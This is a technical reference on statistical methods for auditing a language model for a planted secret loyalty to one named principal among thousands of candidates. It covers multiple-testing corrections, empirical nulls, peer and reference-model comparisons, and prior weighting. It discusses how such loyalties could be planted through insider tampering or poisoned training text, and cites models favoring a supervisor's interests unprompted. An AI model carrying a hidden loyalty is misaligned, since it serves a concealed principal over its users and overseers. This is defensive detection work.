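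A permutation test uses the data to estimate how high the top average score would be by chance. If the model treats all names alike, exchanging the names attached to a prompt's answers should make no difference. For each prompt, the auditor randomly reassigns the 2,000 scores among the names, which preserves any differences in leniency between prompts. He then averages each name's new scores and records the highest of the 2,000 averages.

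The auditor repeats this 999 times to get 999 top scores due to luck. For each real name, he counts the shuffles whose top score was at least as high as that name's actual average, adds 1 and divides by 1,000. This gives a p-value corrected for the whole list, and he flags the name if that value is at or below 0.05. Statisticians call this a max-T test. It controls the family-wise error rate because, when the model favors nobody, a false flag requires the real top score to be among the highest 5% of all 1,000 top scores, real and shuffled.

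A thousand shuffles are enough because a single comparison covers the whole list. If the auditor instead ran a separate permutation test for each name and applied a Bonferroni correction, he would need about 40,000 shuffles to get a p-value as small as 0.000025. Either way, shuffling uses computing time but no queries.

In the running example, the max-T threshold is about 58% favorable answers, almost the same as Bonferroni's, so each name still needs about 600 queries. The advantage of max-T is that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the normal approximation far out in the tail.

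If the auditor sends each prompt several times, they have to shuffle all of a name's answers to that prompt as a block. Shuffling the answers individually would erase the variation in how a name fares from prompt to prompt, so the top scores expected by chance would come out too low. With ten repeats per prompt and the prompt variation assumed earlier, the family-wise error rate would be about 40% instead of 5%.

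The test also assumes that ordinary names are interchangeable on every prompt. If the model rates famous people higher than obscure ones, a famous name could score higher than every shuffled result without being the favored principal. Shuffling only among names of the same kind, such as heads of government, reduces this problem.

### Benjamini–Hochberg by hand

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false flag. The auditor chooses a tolerable rate q, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most r × q/N. The auditor then flags every name up to that rank.

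An auditor who flags every name with a p-value of at most t should expect no more than N × t false flags. If this rule flags r names, the estimated share of those flags that are false is N × t / r. BH flags as many names as it can while keeping this estimate at or below q.

This example uses ten invented candidates and a target of 5%. The table lists the six smallest p-values, and the other four are above 0.3. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for every candidate.

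| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.0130 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0.2100 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 35% |

Bonferroni flags only the first name. Holm's method also flags the second, since 0.0054 is below 0.0056, and stops at the third. BH flags five. The fourth name misses its own threshold, but BH flags it because the fifth name passes. An auditor who used BH's thresholds but stopped at the first failure, as in Holm's method, would wrongly flag only three.

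### One favored name or many

BH is much more lenient than Bonferroni in this table only because several names have small p-values. When the model favors one name out of 2,000, that name will usually be the only one with a very small p-value, and BH's threshold for the smallest p-value is q/2,000. At q = 5% this equals Bonferroni's threshold, so the audit again needs about 600 queries per name. Raising q to 10% lowers the number to about 560. Even an auditor who would accept that half of the flagged names are innocent needs roughly 470.

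The same thing happens when the model favors nobody on the list. Every flag is then false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of flagging anyone.

BH helps when the model favors many names together. Suppose it favors 100 of the 2,000, perhaps all the officials of one ruling party. With 80% power, BH at 5% flags about 80 of them and four innocent names. The threshold at rank 84 is 0.0021, which is 84 times as lenient as Bonferroni's, and each name needs about 343 queries. With 20 favored names, the figure is about 437. (Both figures assume an effect of 10 points for every favored name.)

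The labor economists Kline, Rose and Walters ran a large search of this kind on employers in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and planned four pairs of applications per job. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. This is a swap test in which the companies are both the candidates and the respondents. On average, employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often.

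At a false discovery rate of 5%, they concluded that 23 firms discriminated against Black applicants. The choice of correction mattered a great deal. Applied to the p-values they published, Bonferroni or Holm at 5% would flag 2 firms, and BH would flag 15. (These counts are this reference's own arithmetic.)

Kline and colleagues flagged 23 firms using John Storey's refinement of BH. When its conditions hold, BH keeps the false discovery rate below q times the share of innocent candidates, so it is stricter than necessary when many candidates are guilty. Storey's method estimates the innocent share from the data and loosens the thresholds accordingly. Kline and colleagues estimated that at most 39% of the firms did not discriminate by race. They still flagged 20 firms when they used the upper end of the confidence interval for that share.

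Kline and colleagues also used the same applications to test for discrimination by sex, and there the method found only one firm, even though the gaps between men and women varied more across firms than the racial gaps did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points against 1.9. As many as 83% of firms might not have discriminated by sex at all, and Kline and colleagues attribute the weaker detection to this smaller share of discriminators. In the running example, 99.95% of candidates are innocent, so Storey's refinement would gain practically nothing.

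The 2022 paper lists the 23 firms by industry without naming them. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the same researchers gave firms one to three stars and said they intended to add the names after peer review. Naming firms calls for more caution than choosing which to investigate. A false discovery rate of 5% among 23 firms means that about one of them may well be innocent, and the accuracy of the list as a whole does not help that firm. The researchers put the probability of three or more innocent firms among the 23 at less than 2%.

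Audits of algorithms have begun to use BH as well. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find demographic groups that a model treats differently from the average. In data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the audit flagged Black men under 25, for whom the tool made more positive predictions than average.

An auditor of names can use a null hypothesis that allows a disparity up to a chosen tolerance, so that a tiny difference doesn't become a finding just because the sample is large. The audit then needs more queries. If he ignores any advantage below 2 points, only 8 of the favored name's 10 points count as evidence, and the number of queries per name rises from 600 to about 940.

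Showing that something is wrong somewhere on a list can be much easier than showing where. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) tests whether particular documents were in a model's training data. In one experiment with scientific papers, half of the papers in each collection had been used in training. A test of each collection as a whole detected the presence of training papers in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. BH, with a false discovery rate of 10%, identified fewer than a tenth of the training papers. On medical question-and-answer records, which left stronger traces in the model, BH identified about three quarters of the training records.

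A test of the whole list works when many names each contribute a little evidence, but it is nearly useless when only one name in 2,000 is favored. At 600 queries per name, the favored name raises the list's average favorable rate by 0.005 percentage points, about a tenth of the standard error. An auditor searching for a single principal has to look at the highest scores.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

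An auditor might choose a threshold by weighing how bad each kind of mistake would be, rather than using the conventional 5%. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) derive such a threshold for a regulator deciding which employers to investigate. Investigating an innocent employer incurs a loss of κ, and failing to investigate a guilty one incurs a loss of γ. The regulator minimizes the expected loss by investigating whenever the probability of guilt, given the evidence, exceeds κ/(κ + γ).

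If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed case, the regulator should act only when the probability of guilt is above 95%. This rule also limits false discoveries, because each investigated employer then has less than a 5% chance of being innocent, and so fewer than 5% of investigations will be mistaken on average.

The probability that a candidate is guilty depends on both the evidence about that candidate and how common guilt is among all the candidates. Kline and Walters illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which each job received two applications with white names and two with Black names. Suppose an employer calls back both white applicants and neither Black one. An employer who called back two applicants without regard to race would do this one time in six, so the result alone is weak evidence of discrimination. But discrimination was common enough in that experiment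 that at most 27% of the employers with this result were innocent.

In a search for one favored principal among 2,000 candidates, a name that barely passes the Bonferroni threshold, with 351 favorable answers out of 600, may still be a false flag. Suppose the auditor knows that the model favors one name by exactly 10 points, and initially suspects all 2,000 equally. The probability that this name is the favored one is then only about 70%, and it takes 357 favorable answers to reach 95%. Most flagged names will score higher than 351 and be more suspect, but one that barely passes deserves further testing before anyone makes an accusation.

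Kline and Walters also fitted a model to data from a later experiment and estimated that 17% of employers discriminated by race. With ten applications per job, their approach could identify 7 to 10% of the discriminating employers while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. A regulator who instead used an ordinary p-value threshold of 0.01 would make many more accusations, and most of them would be wrong.

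### Ranking candidates against control names

All the p-values so far, except those from shuffling, rely on a formula for how scores vary by chance. An auditor can avoid the formula by testing a set of control names and checking where each candidate falls among them. If there are m controls, the p-value is

(1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (m + 1)

Niu and colleagues calculate their p-values in this way, using documents known to be absent from the training data. The method requires only that an innocent candidate be as likely as any control to hold any given rank.

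The weakness of ranking a candidate against m controls is that the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(m + 1). With 99 controls, even a candidate that scores far above all of them gets a p-value of 0.01. To reach Bonferroni's threshold for 2,000 candidates, the auditor would need 39,999 controls. At 600 queries each, the controls would take about 24 million queries, 20 times as many as the candidates. Even a list of 25 candidates would require 499 controls.

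Ranking each candidate against the other 1,999 would save these queries, but the top-ranked name would always get a p-value of 1/2,000, whether or not the model favors it. At the 5% level, this method flags exactly 100 names in every audit, barring ties. Invented names used as decoys could provide more controls if the model treats them like real ones, but each decoy still has to be queried.

BH makes ranked p-values more practical when the model favors many names. In the example with 100 favored names, the threshold was 0.0021, and a ranked p-value can get that low with about 475 controls.

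The other way to get by with few controls is to use them to estimate the average and spread of innocent scores, then assume a shape for the distribution. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to screen training datasets for a suspected hidden bias. The method scores the suspected bias and 20 neutral control sentences, and flags the dataset if the bias's score is more than three standard deviations above the controls' average. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones.

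Cho and colleagues call this cutoff deliberately conservative, which is reasonable for testing one suspected bias at a time. On a list of 2,000 names, it would produce about 2.7 false flags if innocent scores follow a normal curve, or about 7 if the auditor uses a t-distribution, as Cho and colleagues do, to allow for estimating the spread from only 20 controls. Their twelve neutral datasets are far too few to reveal an error rate this low. With 20 controls and 2,000 names, Bonferroni would require a cutoff of about 5.2 standard deviations, and the auditor would have to trust the assumed distribution that far from the mean, where 20 controls provide no information.

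### When scores rise and fall together

Scores on the same list are rarely independent. Two executives of one company may score high on the same prompts because the model associates both with the company. Comparing every candidate with the same controls also links the scores, since unusually low control scores make all the candidates look favored.

The second effect can be large. Suppose an auditor compares all 2,000 candidates with one control, using the same number of queries for each name and the uncorrected 5% threshold. The auditor will get 100 false flags on average, but about 740 if the control happens to score two standard errors below its true rate. Using many controls, or the average of the whole list, largely removes this risk.

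Bonferroni and Holm remain valid whatever the relationship between the scores, but BH is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate only under certain conditions. It is enough for the tests to be independent, or to have a kind of positive dependence in which, roughly, a high score for an innocent name never makes high scores for other names less likely. Shared controls usually create this kind of dependence.

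Measuring each name against the average of the list technically breaks the condition, because when one name is above that average, the others must average slightly below it. But with 2,000 equally variable names, the resulting correlation between any two is only about −1/1,999, which is very unlikely to matter.

If the auditor can't rule out other kinds of dependence, he can use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which controls the false discovery rate under any dependence. It runs BH with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 8.2 for 2,000 names. With one favored name, the first threshold becomes about 0.000003 and each name needs about 720 queries. Bonferroni also works under any dependence and needs only 600, so it is the better choice in that case. With 100 favored names, Benjamini–Yekutieli needs about 470 queries per name, more than BH's 343 but fewer than Bonferroni's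 600.

Niu and colleagues prove that BH works without this penalty for ranked p-values, even though all the candidates share the same controls. The proof requires the scores of the controls and the innocent candidates to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. This must hold whatever the guilty candidates score.

In their main experiments, the measured false discovery rate stayed below the 10% target. It exceeded the target in one test on the medical records. For that test, they deliberately filled the control set with records that had long answers, and only a tenth of the tested records had been in the training data. The controls no longer resembled the tested records that had not been in the training data, and no correction for the number of tests can fix that mismatch. An audit of names would have the same problem if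 its controls were less famous than its candidates.

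## Ordinary differences between names

The p-values used so far with Bonferroni, Holm and BH measure how surprising a score would be if the model treated the candidate exactly like everyone else. This is the wrong null hypothesis because models treat hardly any two names exactly alike. They learn associations with a politician's party, a company's industry or a country's wars from their training data, and these associations shift their answers slightly. With enough queries, a test of "exactly no difference" will flag such names because the differences are real, even if nobody has planted the loyalty that the auditor is looking for.

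### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, measured these differences in what they call the largest bias audit to date. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and 228 countries and territories into sentence templates, with four tasks for each type of name and about 1,000 templates per task. Sixteen openly downloadable models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere labeled the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, using four prompt formats. This produced about 1.9 billion data points.

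GPT-5.1 wrote the templates so that the text alone determines the correct label. In one, financial disclosures reveal a politician's undisclosed business ties, which are a conflict of interest whoever the politician is.

Each label k has a weight w_k, which is higher for more favorable labels. The raw score of name e on template j is the average weight under the model's label probabilities:

s(e, j) = Σ w_k × P(label k | template j, name e)

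The researchers then standardize this score against all the other names of the same type. They subtract the mean μ_j of the names' scores on that template and divide by their standard deviation σ_j:

δ(e, j) = (s(e, j) − μ_j) / σ_j

A name's score for a task is its average δ over the templates, and its overall score is the average over the tasks. If names differed only haphazardly from template to template, an average over 1,000 templates would have a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. The most extreme overall scores were many times larger:

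| Type of name | Most favorable | Least favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern +0.55, Alexei Navalny +0.50 | Donald Trump −0.87, Silvio Berlusconi −0.63 |
| Countries and territories | Sweden +0.62, Denmark +0.60 | North Korea −1.26, Gaza Strip −1.01 |
| Companies | Google +0.82, Microsoft +0.69 | PDVSA −0.59, Zimbabwe Defence Industries −0.54 |

Four companies in four countries are very unlikely to have all built models with a secret loyalty to Jacinda Ardern. The group averages suggest a more ordinary explanation. Politicians from the left to the center averaged +0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Women scored higher than men (+0.075 against −0.019), and Western industrialized countries scored far higher than the Global South (+0.277 against −0.053). Western companies also scored higher than those from the Global South, while defense, pharmaceutical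 and real estate firms scored below average.

The direction of these patterns was similar across languages and prompt formats, though the scores were more than twice as large in English as in Russian or Chinese. China and Russia each scored lower in their own language than in English, so prompting in those languages did not make the models favor either country more.

A name's score could change greatly between tasks. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks and −0.427 on judging breaches of international law. Financial companies scored above average on product quality and below average on regulatory violations. An auditor therefore can't assume that a name's ordinary effect on one kind of prompt applies to another.

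Elbouanani and colleagues note in their statistical appendix that almost any difference can look significant in a dataset this large. They therefore average each name's scores first, so that the sample size is the number of names rather than answers. They use the Mann–Whitney test to compare groups of names and the Wilcoxon test to compare the same names under two conditions. Both tests use ranks, because the scores are often skewed or have heavy tails. They also report the size of each difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

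The appendix describes no correction for multiple comparisons, although the paper reports about twenty p-values. A correction would hardly affect the largest findings, such as the 1.9 standard deviation gap between Western countries and the Global South. But the paper mostly tests groups and only ranks individual names, so it doesn't establish whether any one name stands out more than ordinary bias would explain.

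### Why more queries flag more innocent names

Elbouanani and colleagues report scores in standard deviations, which we can't convert into percentage points of favorable answers without knowing each σ_j. So for the running example, we assume that the true effects of innocent names are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 3 points. The favored name's effect is still exactly 10 points.

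With 600 queries per name, sampling error adds a standard deviation of 2.04 points, so the innocent names' measured scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.04²), or 3.63 points. The Bonferroni cutoff of 8.3 points above average is only 2.3 of these standard deviations, so about 22 innocent names exceed it.

| Queries per name | Bonferroni cutoff, in points above average | False flags if innocent effects are all zero | False flags if their standard deviation is 1 point | False flags if it is 3 points |
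|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 8.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 22 |
| 6,000 | 2.6 | 0.05 | 28 | 390 |
| 60,000 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 420 | 780 |

More queries lower the cutoff, but the innocent names' true effects stay the same size. Eventually the audit flags every name the model treats even slightly better than average, which is about half the list. A well-funded auditor could therefore produce a far worse list of suspects than one with a small budget.

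Shuffling scores among the names does not solve this, because it also assumes that ordinary names are interchangeable.

### Fitting the null to the bulk of the scores

The statistician Bradley Efron, in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004), proposed estimating the null distribution from the data when there are hundreds of tests or more. He called the result the empirical null. To apply it, the auditor converts each name's score into a z-value, its distance from the average divided by the sampling standard error. If innocent names had no effects, their z-values would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The auditor draws a smooth curve f(z) through the histogram of z-values and finds the center δ₀ and width σ₀ of its central peak:

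δ₀ = the value of z where f(z) is highest

σ₀ = [−d²/dz² log f(z)]^(−1/2), evaluated at δ₀

The second formula works because the logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola whose curvature gives the standard deviation. The auditor then calculates each p-value from (z − δ₀)/σ₀ instead of z.

The choice of null can change the conclusion. In one of Efron's examples, which compared two types of breast cancer across 3,226 genes, 35 genes counted as interesting under the standard null. The peak of the histogram had a width of 1.58, and no genes counted as interesting under the empirical null.

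In the running example with 600 queries, σ₀ is 1.78, and the Bonferroni cutoff rises from 8.3 points to 14.7. The expected number of false flags falls back to 0.05, but power falls from 80% to about 1%, because the favored name's effect is only 10 points. The cutoff never drops below 4.056 × 3, or about 12.2 points, however many queries the audit uses, so the test almost never flags the favored name.

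The auditor can still use the fitted null to make a shortlist. It predicts that about six innocent names will score above 10 points with 600 queries each, and about one with 6,000. The favored name should therefore be near the top, even though its score doesn't justify an accusation.

The tail of the fitted curve is hard to check. If innocent effects had a standard deviation of 3 points but followed a heavier-tailed t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, about three innocent names would exceed the 12.2-point cutoff even with unlimited queries, compared with 0.05 under a normal curve. This is a realistic concern because Elbouanani and colleagues found heavy tails. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) replaces the normal curve with the weaker assumption that errors are symmetric, but skewed scores would violate that too.

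Estimating the center and width also introduces error. In *Size, power and false discovery rates*, Efron (2007) simulated 1,500 independent tests and found that the estimated width typically varied by about 3%, which would move the auditor's cutoff by less than half a point. The effect can be larger in real data. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) obtained between 102 and 240 discoveries from the same protein data, depending on how the researchers fitted the null.

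### Favoritism hidden in the fitted null

The empirical null relies on the central peak consisting almost entirely of innocent names. One favored name in 2,000 barely affects it. Efron shows that even if 10% of cases have real effects, they can shift the center by at most 0.07 and raise the width from 1 to at most 1.04. At 30%, the limits are 0.27 and 1.22, and the fitted curve begins to include the effects the auditor is trying to find.

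For example, suppose that half the names on a list belong to citizens of one country, and a planted loyalty gives each of them 5 extra points. The average for the whole list rises by 2.5 points, so each favored citizen appears to gain only 2.5. The standard deviation of the true effects also rises from 3 points to 3.9. The fitted null therefore includes the favoritism as normal variation, and hardly any individual citizen stands out. If the loyalty benefited everyone on the list equally, comparing the names with one another would not reveal it.

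Efron includes small but genuine effects in the null because he wants to select a few striking cases for further study. This is less suitable for an audit, where a planted effect of 3 points matters more than an ordinary bias of 10. The empirical null can only identify unusually large effects. An auditor who wants to learn their cause needs some idea of how the model would have treated the name if it had no loyalty.

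### Requiring a minimum effect

A simpler approach is to allow every name the kind of tolerance introduced earlier, here called Δ. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this a minimum-effect test. The auditor flags a name if its score exceeds Δ + z_α × standard error, and the sample-size formula becomes

n = (z_α + z_β)² × variance / (effect − Δ)²

The table gives the queries needed for 80% power at Bonferroni's threshold, still with innocent effects that have a standard deviation of 3 points.

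| Minimum effect Δ | Queries per name | Queries in all | Expected false flags | Innocent names with a true effect above Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 600 | 1.2 million | 22 | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 940 | 1.9 million | 12 | 505 |
| 4 points | 1,670 | 3.3 million | 6 | 182 |
| 6 points | 3,750 | 7.5 million | 3 | 45 |
| 8 points | 15,000 | 30 million | 1 | 8 |

Unlike the empirical null, this test keeps its power against a 10-point effect, but it can still flag innocent names because some of them have true effects above the minimum. As the auditor adds queries, the number of false flags rises toward the value in the last column.

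The number of queries needed depends on the gap between Δ and the effect the auditor hopes to find. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) uses the same gap to define how hard it is to tell a relevant effect from a negligible one. With Δ at 6 points, a loyalty effect of 5 points would be undetectable, and detecting one of 7 points would take about 60,000 queries per name.

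Choosing Δ takes some judgment. *Multiple Testing Of Composite Null Hypotheses With High Dimensional Count Data* (2026) recommends a small value suited to the problem and mentions that geneticists often look for a doubling of a gene's activity. Auditors of names have no comparable convention. They could first measure a set of control names and put Δ near the top of the controls' range. They should do this before looking at the candidates' scores, because otherwise they could choose a value that clears or flags a particular name.

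### Comparing each name with its peers

In his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on a later paper, Efron wrote that the problems to test together are not always "All the ones the investigator put on my desk." An auditor can apply this by comparing a finance minister with other finance ministers rather than with Google and Sweden. These peers serve as matched controls. If they are similar in fame, country and role, most of the ordinary effect cancels:

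peer-adjusted effect = candidate's rate − average rate of its k peers

Suppose matching removes three quarters of the variance in innocent effects, leaving a standard deviation of 1.5 points instead of 3. With 20 peers per candidate and a cutoff that allows for the remaining variation, the audit needs about 1,170 queries per name for 80% power. This is about twice the original 600, but it keeps the false flags under control, which the original test did not. The peers add no cost if they are already on the list. (The calculation assumes that the favored name is exactly 10 points above what its peers get on average.)

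Comparing each candidate with a single peer works poorly, because the peer's own peculiarities affect the result. With one peer per candidate, the same test would need more than 40,000 queries per name. Even with many peers and unlimited queries, the Bonferroni cutoff exceeds 10 points if the standard deviation remaining after matching is above about 2.5 points.

Elbouanani and colleagues found that the politicians whom models treated most alike were mostly people with the same first name, such as two Polish politicians called Piotr. A model that knows little about a person may react to the name itself, so an auditor needs to compare obscure candidates with peers who have similar-sounding names as well as similar jobs.

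The role a prompt gives a person also matters. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports that eight frontier models favored their supervisor's personal interests without being told to. If a prompt makes the candidate the model's boss, the peers must have the same role in their prompts.

Some candidates have no good peers. North Korea was the lowest-scoring country by a wide margin, and its leader may be just as unusual among heads of government. Peers can also be too similar to the candidate. If a model favors an entire ruling party, comparing one of its ministers with the others removes the favoritism along with the ordinary effect. In one audit from Lamerton and Roger's experiments, the favored politician stood out at 18%, against 4 to 8% for four alternatives, but one version of the loyalty spread to similar politicians. An auditor can guard against this by using peers from several parties or countries,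 though they will match the candidate less closely.

### Subtracting a reference model's effect

An auditor with access to a reference model can measure how it treats the same name:

adjusted effect = effect in the suspect model − effect in the reference model

Each effect is already a difference between a candidate and ordinary names, so economists would call this a difference-in-differences. *Loyalty Capture* uses the same kind of design to isolate the influence of a reporting relationship.

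This method can reveal a loyalty that the ordinary effect would hide. Suppose a reference model rates a disliked official 8 points below average and the suspect model rates him 2 points above. The suspect model's score alone looks unremarkable, but the adjusted effect is 10 points.

If ordinary effects are identical in the two models, they cancel. However, both measurements have sampling error, so the variance doubles. Each name then needs 1,200 queries in each model, or 4.8 million for the whole list. If the auditor keeps 600 queries per name in each model, power falls to about 28%. The auditor can reuse the reference results in later audits with the same prompts, and a very large set of reference answers would bring the number of queries needed from the suspect model back toward 600 per name.

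Ordinary effects will rarely cancel completely. If they have a standard deviation of 3 points in both models and a correlation of r between them, the standard deviation after subtraction is 3 × √(2(1 − r)). At a correlation of 0.9 this is 1.3 points, and the audit needs about 1,850 queries per name in each model. At 0.5 it is still 3 points, and at lower correlations subtraction increases it. The correlation must be above about two thirds for a 10-point effect to clear Bonferroni's cutoff at all.

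The base model is the obvious reference, but instruction tuning can change the size of a model's biases. Elbouanani and colleagues report an average magnitude of 0.432 for base models and 0.346 for instruction-tuned models. (They give the same two figures for variation between languages, so one pair may be a mistake.) If the base model rates a name 10 points below average and the tuned model rates it 8 points below, subtracting the base model's effect makes the name look favored by 2 points. The auditor can reduce this error by using the whole list of names to estimate how much the ordinary effects have shrunk, then scaling the reference effects by that amount before subtracting them.

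Subtraction fails if the reference model has the same loyalty, because the favoritism cancels too. A base model is a safe reference only if the attacker intervened after its training. Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that loyalties are uncorrelated across AI companies, which would make another company's model a safer choice. Elbouanani and colleagues found similar group patterns across several companies' models, but this does not guarantee a high correlation for individual names.

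Banerjee's argument is strongest for an insider at a single company. A state could attack several companies, and manipulated text on the public internet could end up in many models' training data. An auditor with the resources should compare the suspect model with both its base model and a model from another company. If a name looks favored only in the second comparison, the cause may be an ordinary difference between the two companies' models or a loyalty already present in the base model.

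## Using prior suspicion and groups of related names

Bonferroni's threshold is the same for a head of government and a junior engineer, although an auditor will usually suspect one more than the other. He can set a looser threshold for the names he suspects most. If he thinks the model may favor a whole party or country, he can also test related names together. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations here use the simplest version of the running example, in which ordinary names have no effects of their own.

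### Weighted thresholds

Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, let investigators give each hypothesis a weight that reflects how plausible they find it. In an audit, each name i gets a weight w_i of zero or more, and the weights average 1 over the whole list. The auditor flags name i if

p-value ≤ w_i × 0.05 / 2,000

The separate chances of a false flag still add up to at most 5%, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5% whatever the weights are. To control the false discovery rate instead, the auditor divides each p-value by its weight and runs BH on the results.

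Suppose that 25 high-priority names share half of the 5% error budget, and the other 1,975 names share the rest.

| | 25 priority names | Other 1,975 names | Any name, without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 40 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0.001 | 0.0000127 | 0.000025 |
| Queries per name for 80% power | 387 | 638 | 600 |
| Power with 600 queries per name | 96% | 75% | 80% |

If the auditor wants 80% power for every name, weighting raises the total from 1.2 million queries to about 1.27 million, but he can test the 25 suspected names with about 9,700 queries instead of 15,000. If he instead keeps 600 queries per name, weighting in this example improves his chance of catching the principal when the probability that the principal is among the 25 exceeds about 22%. If that probability is 50%, overall power rises from 80% to 86%.

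The weights don't need to be exact. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2009) derives the weights that maximize average power when the size of each effect is known. Moderate effects get the most weight, because a test will detect very large ones anyway and will probably miss very small ones. By the same reasoning, if there is a 50% chance that the principal is among the 25 names in the running example, the ideal share of the error budget for those names is about 30%. Giving them 30% instead of half raises overall power only from 86.0% to 86.5%.

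Roeder and Wasserman also show that giving large weights to a few hypotheses increases power a lot if the guess is right and reduces it very little if the guess is wrong. Genovese and colleagues found in simulations that the loss was not serious even when every guess was wrong, but the weights they compared differed by a factor of ten at most. An auditor can make the weights too large. If the 25 names get 90% of the error budget, their power at 600 queries rises only from 96% to 98%, while power for all other names falls from 75% to 63%.

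The extreme case is to test only the top candidates. *Weighted mining of massive collections of p-values by convex optimization* (2016) points out that this amounts to weighting with two values, one of them zero. The 25 names then need only 346 queries each, but the audit cannot detect favoritism toward anyone else.

The auditor must fix the weights before seeing the data. Suppose he tests all 2,000 names first, then makes the 25 highest scorers his priority names and gives each a threshold of 0.001. About two innocent names will have p-values that low by chance, and they will be among the 25. The probability of at least one false flag is then about 86% instead of the intended 5%.

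Weights can come from other data, however. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) describes weights calculated from data independent of the p-values. These weights are valid if their expected size for innocent names stays within a limit. An auditor could therefore set weights from a pilot round of queries, as long as he leaves those queries out of the final test.

### How likely a flagged name is to be the principal

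The auditor can also use his suspicions to interpret a flag. Let π be the probability he assigned to a name before the audit. After a flag, the probability that the model favors this name is

π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × threshold)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model favors someone on the list and suspects all 2,000 names equally. Then π, the prior probability that a given name is the favored one, is 0.1/2,000, or 0.00005. With 600 queries per name, a name that passes the Bonferroni threshold has about a 62% chance of being the favored one.

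If 10% of the audited models have a loyalty, the audit flags the true principal in 8% of cases (80% of 10%) and an innocent name in almost 5%. About 8 flags in 13 are therefore correct, which is fewer than many people would expect from a 5% error rate.

If half of the prior probability, or 0.05, is split evenly among the 25 priority names, each has a prior of 0.002. A flag at the same Bonferroni threshold then raises the probability that a priority name is the favored principal to about 98%. For one of the other 1,975 names, a flag raises it to only about 45%.

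These differences disappear with the weighted thresholds. The threshold for the priority names is 79 times as lenient as the one for the others, which exactly offsets their higher prior. A flag on any name again has about a 62% chance of being correct, assuming 80% power in both groups. An auditor who wants every flag to be equally likely to be correct can therefore divide the error budget in proportion to his prior suspicion of each name. If he would rather have strong evidence against the priority names in particular, he should keep the common threshold.

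These percentages are averages over all the names that pass. A name that barely passes, with 351 favorable answers out of 600, has about a 70% chance of being the principal if the auditor knows that the model favors someone on the list. Under the 10% prior, the chance is only about 19%, or 90% for a priority name.

Kline and Walters could estimate their prior from thousands of employers and adjust for how surprising each decision was. In their fitted model, an employer who contacted only the two white applicants out of four had a 62% probability of discriminating. This rose to 80% if the white applicants also had the weaker résumés. An audit for a single principal contains at most one favored name, so auditors can't use it to estimate how often models favor heads of government or company executives. Until auditors have found loyalties in many models, they will have to set the prior by judgment.

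### The objection that priors are political

A priority list drawn up in Washington would probably begin with Chinese and Russian officials, unlike one drawn up in Beijing. Critics could reasonably object that such weights build the auditor's politics into the result. The objection has some force because the weights determine how the risk of a false flag is divided among names, even though the overall error rate stays at 5%. In the example, an innocent name on the priority list has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, 79 times the chance for an innocent name off the list.

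Equal weights are not neutral either, because they treat an engineer with no known motive as just as suspect as an intelligence service with a record of sabotage. Deciding which names to include is also already a political choice by the auditor.

The harm a biased auditor can do depends on the weights he gives his allies. If he leaves an ally off the priority list, the audit still has a 75% chance of detecting a loyalty to that ally, compared with 80% under equal weights. If he gives the ally a weight of zero, the audit cannot detect that loyalty. Requiring every weight to be at least one half would prevent this and still leave him half of the error budget to allocate according to his suspicions.

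Auditors who disagree can also share the budget by averaging their weights. If two auditors each have 25 priority names, with none in common, a name on either list then needs about 426 queries instead of 387, a modest increase for including both views.

The objection applies more to the Bayesian probabilities than to the weighted thresholds, because the 5% error rate holds however bad the weights are, while a wrong prior makes the 62% and the 98% wrong too. The auditor can address this by publishing the strength of the evidence separately, as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed score if the model favors the name by 10 points, divided by its probability if the model does not favor the name. For 351 favorable answers out of 600, the ratio is about 4,600, and readers can multiply it by their own prior odds.

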